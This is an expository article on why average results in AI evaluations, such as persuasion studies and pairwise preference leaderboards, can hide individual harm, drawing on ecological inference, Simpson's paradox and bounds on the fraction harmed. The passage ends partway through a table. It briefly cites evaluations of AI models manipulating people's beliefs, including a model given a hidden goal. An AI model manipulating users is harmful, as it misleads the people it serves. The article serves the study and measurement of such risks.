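# When Average Results in AI Evaluations Hide Differences Between People

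## What an average leaves out of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an artificial intelligence system. Many evaluations score a system's output against known answers. Others measure what people believe after talking to a chatbot, what they go on to do, or which of two answers they prefer. Researchers usually average these results about people over everyone who took part, but very different patterns can produce the same average. If a chatbot raises support for a policy by five points on average, it may have raised every participant's support by five points, or it may have raised support among most participants and lowered it among a large minority.

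An influence evaluation tests how much an AI system changes people's beliefs, choices or behaviour. A preference evaluation collects choices between options or ratings of them, usually from people comparing AI responses and sometimes from a model comparing outcomes. An item is one question, topic or task on which researchers measure a response, so in a persuasion study each topic is an item.

### How an influence evaluation works

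Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design typical of the field. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants rated the stance again afterward. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject, to measure how much ratings change when nobody tries to persuade the participant.

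The persuasive effect is the difference between the mean second rating after persuasion and the mean second rating in the control group. By this measure, elite competitive debaters had an effect of 8.3 percentage points, and AI systems exceeded that by 4.6 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had earlier used the same calculation with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. An item's mean shift is the average change in response to it across all participants, and a table of mean shifts by topic is a common way to present the results. The design also suits product comparisons. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned chatbot users to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI.

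Some evaluators count people instead of averaging their scores. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had participants in Britain, the United States and India rate a belief from 0 to 100, talk to a model or read information cards, and then rate the belief again. They counted how many people strengthened a belief in the direction the model argued for, and how many crossed the midpoint to the model's side. They reported each count as an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome among people who talked to the model divided by the odds among people who saw the cards. Counting reveals more about individuals than averaging does, but it puts participants who moved away from the model's position in the same category as those who did not move.

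### How votes become a win rate

Most preference evaluations of AI systems use pairwise choices. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known example, a platform that shows a person responses from two models and records which response the person prefers. The current website, Arena, keeps the models anonymous while people vote. The simplest summary is a model's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. A tie commonly counts as half a win.

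A raw win rate flatters a model that happened to meet weak opponents. For that reason, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, the platform ranks models with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength β and sets

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_b − β_a)).

When the strengths are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards one as a's lead grows. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which people play and compare browser games built by coding agents, includes both the plain share of wins and the win rate that the fitted strengths imply against an average opponent.

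The adjustment corrects for differences between opponents but not between voters, because it gives each model one strength for everybody. Suppose model a beats model b in 60% of votes. Every voter may favour a in six comparisons out of ten, or 60% of voters may always choose a while the other 40% always choose b. Telling these cases apart requires several votes from each identified voter, which the Arena data do not provide. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data omit the voter's identity, although one person may have cast many votes.

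### Two systems with the same averages

In an invented example, 100 people talk to a chatbot about two accurate statements about health, so a higher rating brings a person closer to the truth. Everyone's starting ratings leave room to move either way, and no rating would have changed without the conversation. With the uniform system, all 100 people move up by 5 points on both topics. With the split system, 60 people move up by 15 points on each topic and 40 move down by 10. Both systems have a mean shift of 5 points, since 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 for the split system.

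| System | Mean shift, topic 1 | Mean shift, topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +5 | +5 |
| Split | +5 | +5 |

Nobody can tell the systems apart using only this table. Recruiting more participants would not help, because it would only make each +5 estimate more precise.

The average effect is the mean difference a treatment makes across a population, compared with a control condition. It is +5 for both systems. The individual effect is the difference the treatment makes to one person. With the uniform system it is +5 for everyone, and with the split system it is +15 for some people and −10 for others. The example can state individual effects, but a real study never observes them directly because nobody can both have and not have the same conversation.

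Only the split system produces a sign reversal, an effect that is positive for some people or groups and negative for others. Terms used in AI testing can make reversals easy to overlook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the popular term "uplift" implies improvement, while a treatment effect may be negative, null or positive.

The fraction harmed is the share of people whose outcome is worse with the treatment than it would have been without it. It is zero for the uniform system and 40% for the split one. Computing it requires judging which direction is worse, which here depends on whether the statements are accurate. On a question such as the right level of income tax, a fall of 10 points shows that a person changed their mind, but not whether the change harmed them.

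A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share a recorded characteristic. Suppose the researchers asked beforehand whether each participant trusts doctors, and the 40 people who moved down are the same 40 who said no. The subgroup effects are then +15 for people who trust doctors and −10 for people who don't. If the researchers recorded only age, and 60% of each age group moved up while 40% moved down, every age group shows an effect of +5, just as it would with the uniform system.

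Published subgroup results are averages too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gives separate estimates for people who already supported a petition and for everyone else. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues examined 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups and found a statistically significant advantage for AI in 45. That is good evidence that the AI's advantage does not reverse along those lines, but it does not show how individuals differ within each subgroup.

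### Matching means, spreads and people

The same ambiguity arises when researchers ask whether two sets of answers agree, such as a language model's predictions of survey answers and the respondents' actual answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of agreement, which it calls "fidelity". Item-mean agreement requires the same average answer to each item. Distributional agreement also requires the answers to each item to spread around that average in the same way. Individual agreement requires the same answer for each person. Of the 52 empirical papers reviewed that apply such predictions, 35 tested only item-mean agreement.

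Shuffling the answers shows why the levels differ. We could write each participant's rating of topic 1 on a card, shuffle the cards and deal them back out, then do the same separately for topic 2. Each topic would keep its mean and its entire spread, because its pile would contain the same cards. Individual agreement would be lost, because most people would now hold someone else's answer.

This lost information can matter even to someone who isn't interested in any particular person. In the split system, the same 40 of 100 people lost ground on both topics. If the shifts were shuffled among people separately for each topic, about 16 people would have two losses (0.4 × 0.4), about 48 would have one loss and one gain, and about 36 would have two gains. A chart of the shifts on either topic would look the same before and after the shuffle. An analyst who processes each item separately therefore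 can't tell whether the losses fall on the same people.

The uniform and split systems have only item-mean agreement. Their shifts have standard deviations of 0 and about 12 points, respectively, so in this noise-free example a chart of the shifts would show the difference that the table of means leaves out.

### Four kinds of divergence

Results can vary across items, recorded subgroups, individuals, and repeated answers by the same person. People often mistake evidence of one kind of variation for evidence of another.

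Differences between items are the easiest to see, since a table of the means for each topic shows them. In the public policy and finance experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, people who talked to the model were more likely to strengthen their belief than people who saw the cards. In the health experiment, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative techniques did worse than the cards. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the subject. Because these were separate experiments, they don't show whether any one person would respond in opposite directions to different subjects.

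Recorded subgroups can disagree on individual comparisons even when the overall ranking stays the same. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd raters on 2,885 pairs of AI responses where each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, yet both groups' votes ranked the six models in the same order. The reversals nearly cancelled out in the totals. Jha warns against taking comfort from the matching rankings, because the gaps between the six models are wide and models on longer leaderboards are closer together.

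Individuals differ in ways that group labels miss. Some people rate almost everything higher than others do, and people also differ in how they rate particular items. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a person who likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. Knowing how generously that person rates things in general would not help predict either taste.

The fourth kind of divergence is measurement noise, the change in one person's answer when they are asked the same question again. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations with a language model, reports a correlation of .94 between first and second opinions in the control group. Even this high a correlation allows sizable changes in individual answers. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points both times, the change from first answer to second has a standard deviation of almost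 9 points.

Noise of that size can make ratings fall even under the uniform system, which truly moves everyone up by 5. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 28% of participants will record a lower rating after the conversation than before it, although the system harmed none of them. The raw share of participants whose ratings fell is therefore a poor estimate of the share harmed.

### When the average is the right number

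An average multiplied by the number of people gives a total, so the average is the right figure for a decision that depends only on the total. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) investigated whether chatbots can persuade large numbers of voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning. Such a campaign cares about net votes gained per dollar, and a vote lost in one household cancels a vote won in another. If each point of change in opinion yields the same number of votes, the uniform and split systems are equally useful to the campaign. Similarly, the campaign can calculate its total cost from the mean cost per conversation and the number of conversations.

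It is harder to judge whether an average suits a safety threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the capability levels at which the company considers its models potentially dangerous. It defines the level for harmful manipulation partly by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a total, so an average of harm would suit this definition, but evaluations measure average changes in belief or behaviour. The average change can stand in for average harm only if harm grows in proportion to the change and one person's gain makes up for another's loss. If harm instead begins when someone moves more than 5 points away from the truth, then among a million users the uniform system harms nobody and the split system harms 400,000.

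Pooled results inform some release decisions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people that compared a chatbot with flashcards. The odds ratios for changed beliefs and behaviour did not come near the company's alert thresholds, and Google judged the model acceptable for deployment after this and its other tests. The comparison helps measure how persuasive the model is overall, but the same odds ratios could occur even if a small group of people had large losses.

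Totals can also reveal harm that a per-person threshold would miss. Akbulut and colleagues observe that low-level harm to each person may add up to large-scale harm to a society.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a benefit to one user does not undo significant harm to another. A company that owes every user a duty of care needs to know how many people end up worse off and how much the worst-affected lose. In the split system, 40% of users end up worse off and the worst-affected lose 10 points, but neither figure can be worked out from the average of +5.

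## What group averages can and cannot say about individuals

Election analysts often know how many people in a county voted for each candidate and how many belong to each racial group, but not how any one person voted, because ballots are secret. Estimating how each racial group voted from these totals is an example of ecological inference, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them.

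Readers of an AI evaluation are in the same position as the analysts when the report gives averages for each country or topic but no data on individual participants.

### Robinson's census correlations

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together along a straight line, at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. An individual correlation is calculated from data on each person, while an ecological correlation uses each group's average or percentage.

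Robinson's classic 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared correlations across individuals with correlations across groups. It used 1930 United States census figures on about 97 million people aged ten and over to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, first across persons, then across the 48 states, then across the Census Bureau's nine large regions.

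| Correlation of illiteracy with | Persons | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | .203 | .773 | .946 |
| Being born abroad | .118 | −.526 | −.619 |

About 16% of Black people in the data were illiterate, compared with just under 3% of white people. The gap is large, but the correlation between race and literacy among individuals is modest because most people in both groups could read. Someone who saw only the nine regional percentages might conclude that race almost determined literacy.

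The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy is positive for individuals but negative for states and regions. Nearly 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with about 3% of people born in the country. Yet the states and regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. Researchers later found that Robinson had used the wrong data for the state correlation. The corrected state correlation is about −.46, which is still negative.

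Robinson explained the discrepancy by noting that the ecological correlation uses only each region's totals, while the individual correlation depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents, and these totals would be the same whether none of the Black residents were illiterate or all of them were. The actual number was about 4,000, which can't be worked out from the totals.

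The idea is older than Robinson's paper. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes an article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that points to a 1939 paper by E. L. Thorndike on the same fallacy.

### The identity behind the reversal

An exact formula connects the individual and ecological correlations. Take two measurements, X and Y, on people who belong to groups. Each person's distance from the overall average of X is the group's distance from that average plus the person's distance from the group's own average. The same is true of Y. If we multiply each person's X distance by their Y distance and average over everyone, the cross terms cancel, because distances from a group's own average sum to zero within the group. Two parts remain: the covariance between the group averages and the average covariance within groups. (Covariance is correlation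 before rescaling to the range from −1 to 1.) Rescaling gives

r_total = η_X · η_Y · r_between + √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_within

Here r_total is the individual correlation across everyone, and r_between is the ecological correlation, with each group weighted by its size. The term r_within is the correlation between people's deviations from their own group's averages on X and Y. The quantity η_X² is the share of the variance in X that lies between groups, and η_Y² is the same share for Y.

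The individual correlation is a weighted sum of the ecological correlation and the correlation within groups. The ecological correlation gets little weight when most of the variance lies within groups. Suppose that 5% of the variance in each of foreign birth and illiteracy lay between regions. The regional correlation of −.619 would then contribute only 0.05 × −.619, or about −.03. For the individual correlation to be .118, the correlation within regions would have to be about .16. Immigrants would tend to be less literate than other people in the same region, and this pattern would easily outweigh the opposite one among regions.

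The formula also shows that the ecological and individual correlations can be equal only if the within-group correlation is at least as strong as the total one. Robinson thought this would almost never happen, since people within an area tend to resemble one another, and he concluded that ecological correlations cannot be used in place of individual ones.

He also noted that ecological correlations usually grow as areas get larger. In his data, the correlation between race and illiteracy rose from .773 to .946 when he used regions instead of states. An evaluator who merges fifty narrow topics into five broad ones may see a correlation strengthen for the same reason, even though participants' responses have not changed.

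### Topic averages that match while people do not

AI evaluations often group results by topic. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether chatbots A and B affect people in the same way. Participants discuss four topics with A and then, once their opinions have returned to where they started, with B. Suppose also that half the participants respond strongly to A and badly to B, and the other half do the opposite.

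| Topic | Mean shift, A | Mean shift, B | First half: A, B | Second half: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +12, −8 | −8, +12 |
| 2 | +4 | +4 | +14, −6 | −6, +14 |
| 3 | +6 | +6 | +16, −4 | −4, +16 |
| 4 | +8 | +8 | +18, −2 | −2, +18 |

The topic means match exactly, so their correlation is 1. Within every topic the correlation is −1, because each person who gained with one chatbot lost with the other. About 5% of the variance in shifts lies between topics, so the formula gives a total correlation of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1), or about −.90.

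If people's responses to A were unrelated to their responses to B within each topic, the within-topic correlation would be zero and the total correlation would be about .05. The topic means would still correlate perfectly, and a larger sample would not reveal the difference.

The evaluator can calculate a within-topic correlation only if the same people took part in both evaluations, or if a model predicted the answers of particular people. Even then, measurement noise pulls the correlation towards zero, so it may be low even when people's true responses agree.

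### Simpson's paradox

The ecological fallacy arises when someone has only group averages and uses them to guess about individuals. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship holds in every subgroup but reverses when the subgroups are combined. This can happen even when the evaluator has a complete record of every person.

Suppose 2,000 people choose between talking to a chatbot and reading information cards about a medical question. The evaluator then counts how many people's beliefs became more accurate.

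| Knowledge beforehand | Improved with chatbot | Improved with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| High | 160 of 200 (80%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
| Everyone | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |

The chatbot group did 10 points better at each level of knowledge but 14 points worse overall. Most people who chose the chatbot knew little to begin with, and people with little knowledge improved less often whichever option they chose. The overall comparison therefore mixes the difference between the options with the difference between the people who chose them. If equal numbers of people from each level of knowledge had chosen each option, 60% of the chatbot group would have improved, compared with 50% of the other group.

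The same table can produce an ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of treating a correlation between groups as if it described individuals. In the low-knowledge group, 80% used the chatbot and 38% of the group improved, while in the high-knowledge group, 20% used it and 72% improved. A reader who knew only these figures might infer that the chatbot held people back. In the formula, the pattern between the two groups contributes about −.20 to the correlation between using the chatbot and improving, and the pattern within them contributes about +.06, for a total of about −.14. Simpson's paradox, by contrast, is the difference in sign between the within-group and total correlations.

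Random assignment guards against this kind of reversal because it gives each option about the same mix of people. Without it, the evaluator should compare people who had similar characteristics before they chose. Splitting people by something the chatbot itself changed, such as how confident they felt afterwards, can make the comparison misleading. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, connect Simpson's paradox and ecological inference to the problem of leaving a relevant variable out of an analysis.

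### Inferring group patterns from individuals

It can also be a mistake to infer how groups differ from how individuals differ. In the 2004 US presidential election, 62% of voters with incomes above $200,000 chose the Republican, George W. Bush, compared with 36% of voters with incomes of $15,000 or less. But Bush won the fifteen poorest states, and his Democratic opponent, John Kerry, won nine of the eleven richest.

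People have made mistakes with American voting data both when inferring how individuals vote from state results and when doing the reverse. Gelman (2006) criticised two researchers who found that states with more inequality voted more Democratic and concluded that the party's campaigns had appealed to both the rich and the poor. Polls of individual voters showed the Democrats doing much better among the poor than among the rich.

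Suppose an AI evaluator finds that people who use a chatbot more also trust it more. Predicting from this that countries with more use will have more trust is the converse error, because the two correlations can have opposite signs. News coverage of chatbot failures might lower everyone's trust in countries where chatbots are common, while heavy users there remain more trusting than their compatriots. A regulator deciding which countries need attention should look at country-level data, even though those data would be poor evidence about individual users.

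### What the totals establish by themselves

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed in 1953 that group totals set firm limits on what the individuals in the group can have done, even if we assume nothing about how they behaved.

Suppose an evaluation reports that 70% of users shifted their opinion and 60% are heavy users. Out of every 100 users, 70 shifted and 40 are light users. Even if all 40 light users shifted, the other 30 users who shifted must be heavy users. So at least 30 of the 60 heavy users shifted, and at most all 60 did, which is a range of 50% to 100%.

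In general, if x is the share of heavy users and s is the share of all users who shifted, the share of heavy users who shifted lies between

max(0, (s − (1 − x)) / x) and min(1, s / x).

By the same reasoning, between 25% and 100% of light users shifted. The higher the share of heavy users who shifted, the lower the share of light users who did. If 50% of heavy users shifted, all the light users did, and if all the heavy users shifted, only 25% of light users did. The totals therefore don't show whether heavy users were persuaded more or less often than light users.

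Duncan and Davis's example, which Cho and Manski reproduce, concerned 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were not white and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Given only these totals, the share of nonwhite women in domestic service could be anything from 0 to 100%. But at least 6,073 white women must have worked in it, and the share among white women must lie between 1.6% and 8.8%. The totals narrow the range for the large group but not for the small one, which is discouraging for AI evaluations because the group of most concern may be a small minority of users.

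Breaking the totals down by site can narrow the bounds. Suppose the same users come from two sites of 100 people each. At site 1, 90% are heavy users and 80% of all users shifted, so between 70 and 80 of the 90 heavy users must have shifted. At site 2, 30% are heavy users and 60% of all users shifted, so anywhere from none to all of the 30 heavy users may have shifted. Across both sites, between 70 and 110 of the 120 heavy users shifted, or 58% to 92%. Site 1 narrows the bounds most because nearly everyone there is a heavy user.

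### Goodman's regression

To get one number instead of a range, an analyst has to assume something about how people behave. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman set out what that would take. Let h be the share of heavy users who shift and l the share of light users who shift. At each site,

s = h · x + l · (1 − x).

One site gives one equation with two unknowns, h for heavy users and l for light users. A second site adds another equation, but also two more unknowns, unless h and l are the same at both sites. Goodman's constancy assumption is that h and l are the same at every site, apart from chance. Under that assumption, the example has a single solution, with h at 83% and l at 50%. With many sites, the analyst plots each site's average result, s, against its share of heavy users, x, and fits a straight line. The line's height at x = 1 estimates h, and its height at x = 0 estimates l.

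Cho and Manski stress that Goodman was not recommending the method for general use. He wanted to show how strong an assumption it required, and he thought it would work only in very special circumstances.

The 1968 US presidential election shows how constancy can fail. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, plotted county votes for the segregationist candidate George Wallace against the Black share of the population. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents, so a line fitted to those counties implies that Black voters favoured him. In a survey of that election, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him. White voters were more likely to support Wallace in counties with larger Black populations, so their rate of support was not constant across counties.

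The neighbourhood model gives a different answer from an equally simple assumption, that people in the same area behave alike whatever group they belong to. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2009) illustrate it in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a review that first appeared in 1998. In their example, a precinct has 100 Hispanic and 400 other voters, and a Hispanic candidate receives 90 votes. Hispanic voters make up one fifth of the precinct, so the model assigns them one fifth of the candidate's votes, or 18. The totals alone are consistent with any number from 0 to 90.

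Applied to the two sites, the competing assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Heavy users who shifted | Light users who shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Same rates at both sites (Goodman) | 83% | 50% |
| Usage makes no difference within a site (neighbourhood model) | 75% | 63% |
| None (bounds) | 58% to 92% | 38% to 88% |

Both models reproduce the totals at both sites exactly, so we can't use the totals to choose between them. The totals are also consistent with light users shifting far more often than heavy users (88% versus 58%).

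### King's method and the dispute over it

King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined the bounds with a statistical model. Each site's totals limit its pair of rates, h and l, to a line segment. At site 1 the segment runs from 78% of heavy users and 100% of light users to 89% of heavy users and no light users. King assumed that the pairs from all sites come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%, and estimated that distribution from the totals. The distribution indicates which points on each site's segment are more likely. The model allows rates to vary from site to site and keeps each site's estimates within its bounds.

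King reported accurate results on several datasets where the true answers were known, including some where older methods gave impossible answers, such as a negative share of African Americans voting. He acknowledged that no method could be precisely right every time, but offered diagnostic checks to help users see when to modify the assumptions.

In the test data that Freedman and colleagues used, King's estimates were far from the truth and the neighbourhood model did better. King (1999) replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* that they had misunderstood his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2009) held to their main objection in *Rejoinder to King*, writing that the method works when its assumptions hold but that its diagnostics do not separate the cases where it works from those where it fails.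 Many different patterns of individual behaviour produce the same totals, so the totals cannot show which pattern is true.

Later work largely supports the objection. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model, like Goodman's regression, requires a group's behaviour to be unrelated, on average, to its share of an area's population. Letting rates vary around a common average does not remove this requirement. Cho and Manski cite simulations in which King's method and ordinary regression gave nearly identical estimates in the vast majority of cases.

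Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested the methods on North Carolina's voter records, which list the race and party registration of more than five million individuals. They gave the methods only the totals for each of 2,465 precincts. In reality, 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method put the gap at 72 points. A newer method that adjusts for income, education and other features of each precinct reduced the error by 6 points but still overestimated the gap. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts disproportionately influenced the estimates.

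Totals can sometimes prove an assumption wrong. In part of a Wisconsin congressional district, the regression line implied that an impossible 102% of Donald Trump's voters had also backed the Republican candidate for Congress. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that a more general regression can test for violations of constancy and for the neighbourhood model, but such a test still depends on choosing the right form of regression. An estimate within the bounds may also be badly wrong, as King's was in North Carolina.

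Other researchers have focused on reporting the uncertainty honestly. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) describes a way to calculate wider margins of error. In New Zealand's 1996 election, the true share of voters who split their vote between parties fell within the method's 95% intervals in 95.5% of districts. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* uses bounds but narrows them by assuming that a group's behaviour changes steadily, if at all, with the make-up of its area. In tests on 8,430 datasets with known answers, the narrower bounds applied to 88%. In those datasets, they were about 44% tighter on average and contained the truth about 99% of the time.

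Election analysts have to work with totals because ballots are secret, but an AI evaluator usually has each participant's answers and can count how many heavy users shifted. If the evaluator publishes that count, readers don't need Goodman's or King's assumptions. However, even complete records don't show individual effects. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that causal inference has the same structure as ecological inference, with two unknown quantities behind each observation. An experiment without further assumptions can therefore usually only set bounds on the fraction harmed.

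## How much individual harm a randomised experiment can detect

With enough participants, a randomised experiment reliably estimates the average effect across all participants and within each recorded subgroup. It usually can't estimate the fraction of people harmed, because that depends on how each person would have fared in both conditions.

### Potential outcomes

Each participant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but researchers observe only one of the two outcomes for each participant. This notation assumes that treating one person does not change another person's outcome.

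Suppose the treatment is a conversation with a chatbot, and the outcome is 1 if the person later answers a medical question correctly and 0 if not. The chatbot helps people who would be right only with it and harms people who would be right only without it. Everyone else would be right either way or wrong either way.

Because people are assigned to the chatbot at random, the average outcome in the treated group estimates the average Y(1) for the whole population, and the average outcome in the control group estimates the average Y(0). The difference between these two population averages is the average effect, since an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. The same reasoning works within any subgroup that the researchers recorded beforehand.

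The fraction of people harmed depends on how each person's Y(1) compares with their own Y(0), and the experiment never observes both for the same person. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where half of users click with the old design and half click with the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked before from clicking and led all the others to click.

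### Bounds on the fraction harmed

Suppose 50% of the control group answer correctly, compared with 60% of the people who talked to the chatbot. Anyone the chatbot harmed must be right without it and wrong with it. Only 40% of people are wrong with it, so it harmed at most 40%. It may also have harmed nobody and helped 10%. Both of these populations of 100 people would produce the same results:

| | Helped | Harmed | Right either way | Wrong either way |
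|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 10 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Most harm | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The reasoning is the same as for the Duncan–Davis bounds, but it uses the success rates of the experiment's treated and control groups instead of a site's totals.

Kallus showed how far recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Let p₀ be a subgroup's success rate without the treatment and p₁ its success rate with it. The fraction harmed then lies between

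average of max(0, p₀ − p₁) and average of min(p₀, 1 − p₁),

where both averages are over subgroups, weighted by size. The term p₀ − p₁ is the subgroup effect with its sign reversed, so only subgroups that did worse on average raise the lower bound.

Suppose the researchers had recorded which half of the participants already knew something about the subject:

| Group | Right without chatbot | Right with chatbot | Least harm | Most harm |
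|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Informed | 90% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 25% | 35% |

The overall success rates are the same as before, but the results now prove that the chatbot harmed at least a quarter of people. Limiting the chatbot to novices would reduce the share harmed to between 0% and 5% of the whole population, and 85% would answer correctly.

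These bounds are sharp, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind could not narrow them. If every recorded subgroup gains on average, the lower bound stays at zero, and the evaluation neither proves harm nor rules it out.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with job counselling from public or private providers. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. Including personal characteristics in the analysis raised the lower bound on the share of people harmed from zero to above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch must have harmed some people.

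Noise can make a subgroup look harmed, which can inflate the estimated lower bound. If the true effect were zero in every subgroup and each estimate had a standard error of 10 points, putting the estimates directly into the formula would suggest that the treatment harmed about 4% of people. Kallus's procedure fits its prediction models on one part of the data, applies them to another, and corrects for errors in the models. Under stated conditions, some mistakes in the models make the bounds wider than necessary but still valid.

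### When the exact fraction is known

Kallus also proved that unlimited data would reveal the exact fraction of people harmed by switching to the treatment only if, in practically every subgroup, everyone in at least one arm has the same outcome. For instance, if all the untreated people in a subgroup succeed, every failure among the treated is a harm, and if none of them succeed, the treatment cannot harm anyone.

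Real results rarely meet this condition, but they can come close. In an ulcer trial that Senn (2019) discusses, 87.3% of patients healed on one drug and 92.1% on another. At most 7.9% could have been worse off on the better drug, because only 7.9% failed to heal on it.

Assumptions can narrow the range further. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) derives tighter bounds by limiting the correlation between the two potential outcomes. In the chatbot example, ruling out a negative correlation lowers the upper bound from 40% to 20% without subgroups, and narrows the range from 25–35% to 25–28% when applied within both the novice and informed groups. This assumes that people who would be right without the chatbot are at least as likely as others in their group to be right with it. The experiment's data can't test this assumption, which would be false if the chatbot mainly confused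 people who knew the answer.

The fraction harmed also means something different if chance affects people's answers. In this case, *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) treats harm as a probability instead of a count of people with fixed responses. If someone guesses between two answers both with and without the chatbot, and the two guesses are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that they are right without it and wrong with it. This adds to the fraction harmed, although the chatbot didn't change the person's chance of being right.

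### From right answers to ratings

Most persuasion studies use ratings instead of right and wrong answers. Kallus extended the bounds to such outcomes by comparing the arms at every possible threshold. If 30% of treated people give a rating below 40, but only 20% of the control group give a rating at or below 40, the treatment must have lowered the ratings of at least 10% of people. The largest such gap at any threshold is the lower bound. The upper bound is 100% minus the largest gap in the other direction. As before, the analyst can calculate both bounds within subgroups and average them.

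The range of possible values for the fraction of people harmed can be very wide, even with data from a randomised experiment. Suppose higher ratings are better, ratings in each arm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the average is 5 points higher in the treated arm. The fraction harmed could be anything from 0 to 92%. Up to 76% of people could have lost more than 10 points, provided the others gained a great deal.

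Recording each person's rating beforehand can lower the upper bounds, because it allows comparisons between people who started from the same rating. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, first and second ratings correlated at .94. If the correlation were that high in both arms, the upper bounds would fall to about 77% for any loss and 38% for a loss of more than 10 points.

The fraction harmed counts small and large losses alike. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues against choosing treatments by minimising this fraction. In the paper's tuberculosis example, that rule rates weak antibiotics at least as highly as strong ones.

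*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies the average effect on the worst-affected share of people, such as the worst-affected 10%. This measure takes the size of the effects into account. In the example with novices and informed people, the success rate of the worst-affected half falls by between 50 and 70 percentage points, while the overall rate rises by 10.

For ratings, this measure can vary widely even when the two arms look identical. Suppose ratings in both arms follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Nobody loses anything if each person's two potential outcomes correlate perfectly, but if the correlation is .9, the worst-affected 10% lose almost 20 points on average.

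Subgroup effects give only a best-case estimate of how the worst-affected people fare, because people who lose a lot may belong to subgroups that do well on average. To limit how much worse they could fare, the analyst has to assume something about how effects vary within subgroups. For example, if nobody's effect is more than 5 points below their subgroup's average, the average effect on the worst-affected share of people is at most 5 points below the best-case estimate.

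### Harm through different causal paths

A treatment can harm people in one way while helping them in another. A chatbot might give someone accurate information but also lead them to read less news. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines the fraction of people harmed through each path separately. Direct harm occurs if the chatbot would leave a person worse off even if they read as much news as they would have without it. Indirect harm occurs if, given that the person uses the chatbot, the resulting change in their news reading leaves them worse off.

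The two fractions do not add up to the total. Suppose half the population gains from the information and loses just as much from the change in reading, while the reverse is true for the other half. The direct and indirect fractions are then both 50%, but the total is zero because each person's gain and loss cancel out.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to an American experiment that offered poor families housing vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was an adult mental health score, which earlier analyses had found improved on average.

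| Path | Estimated bounds on the fraction harmed |
|---|---|
| Direct, apart from neighbourhood poverty | 32% to 46% |
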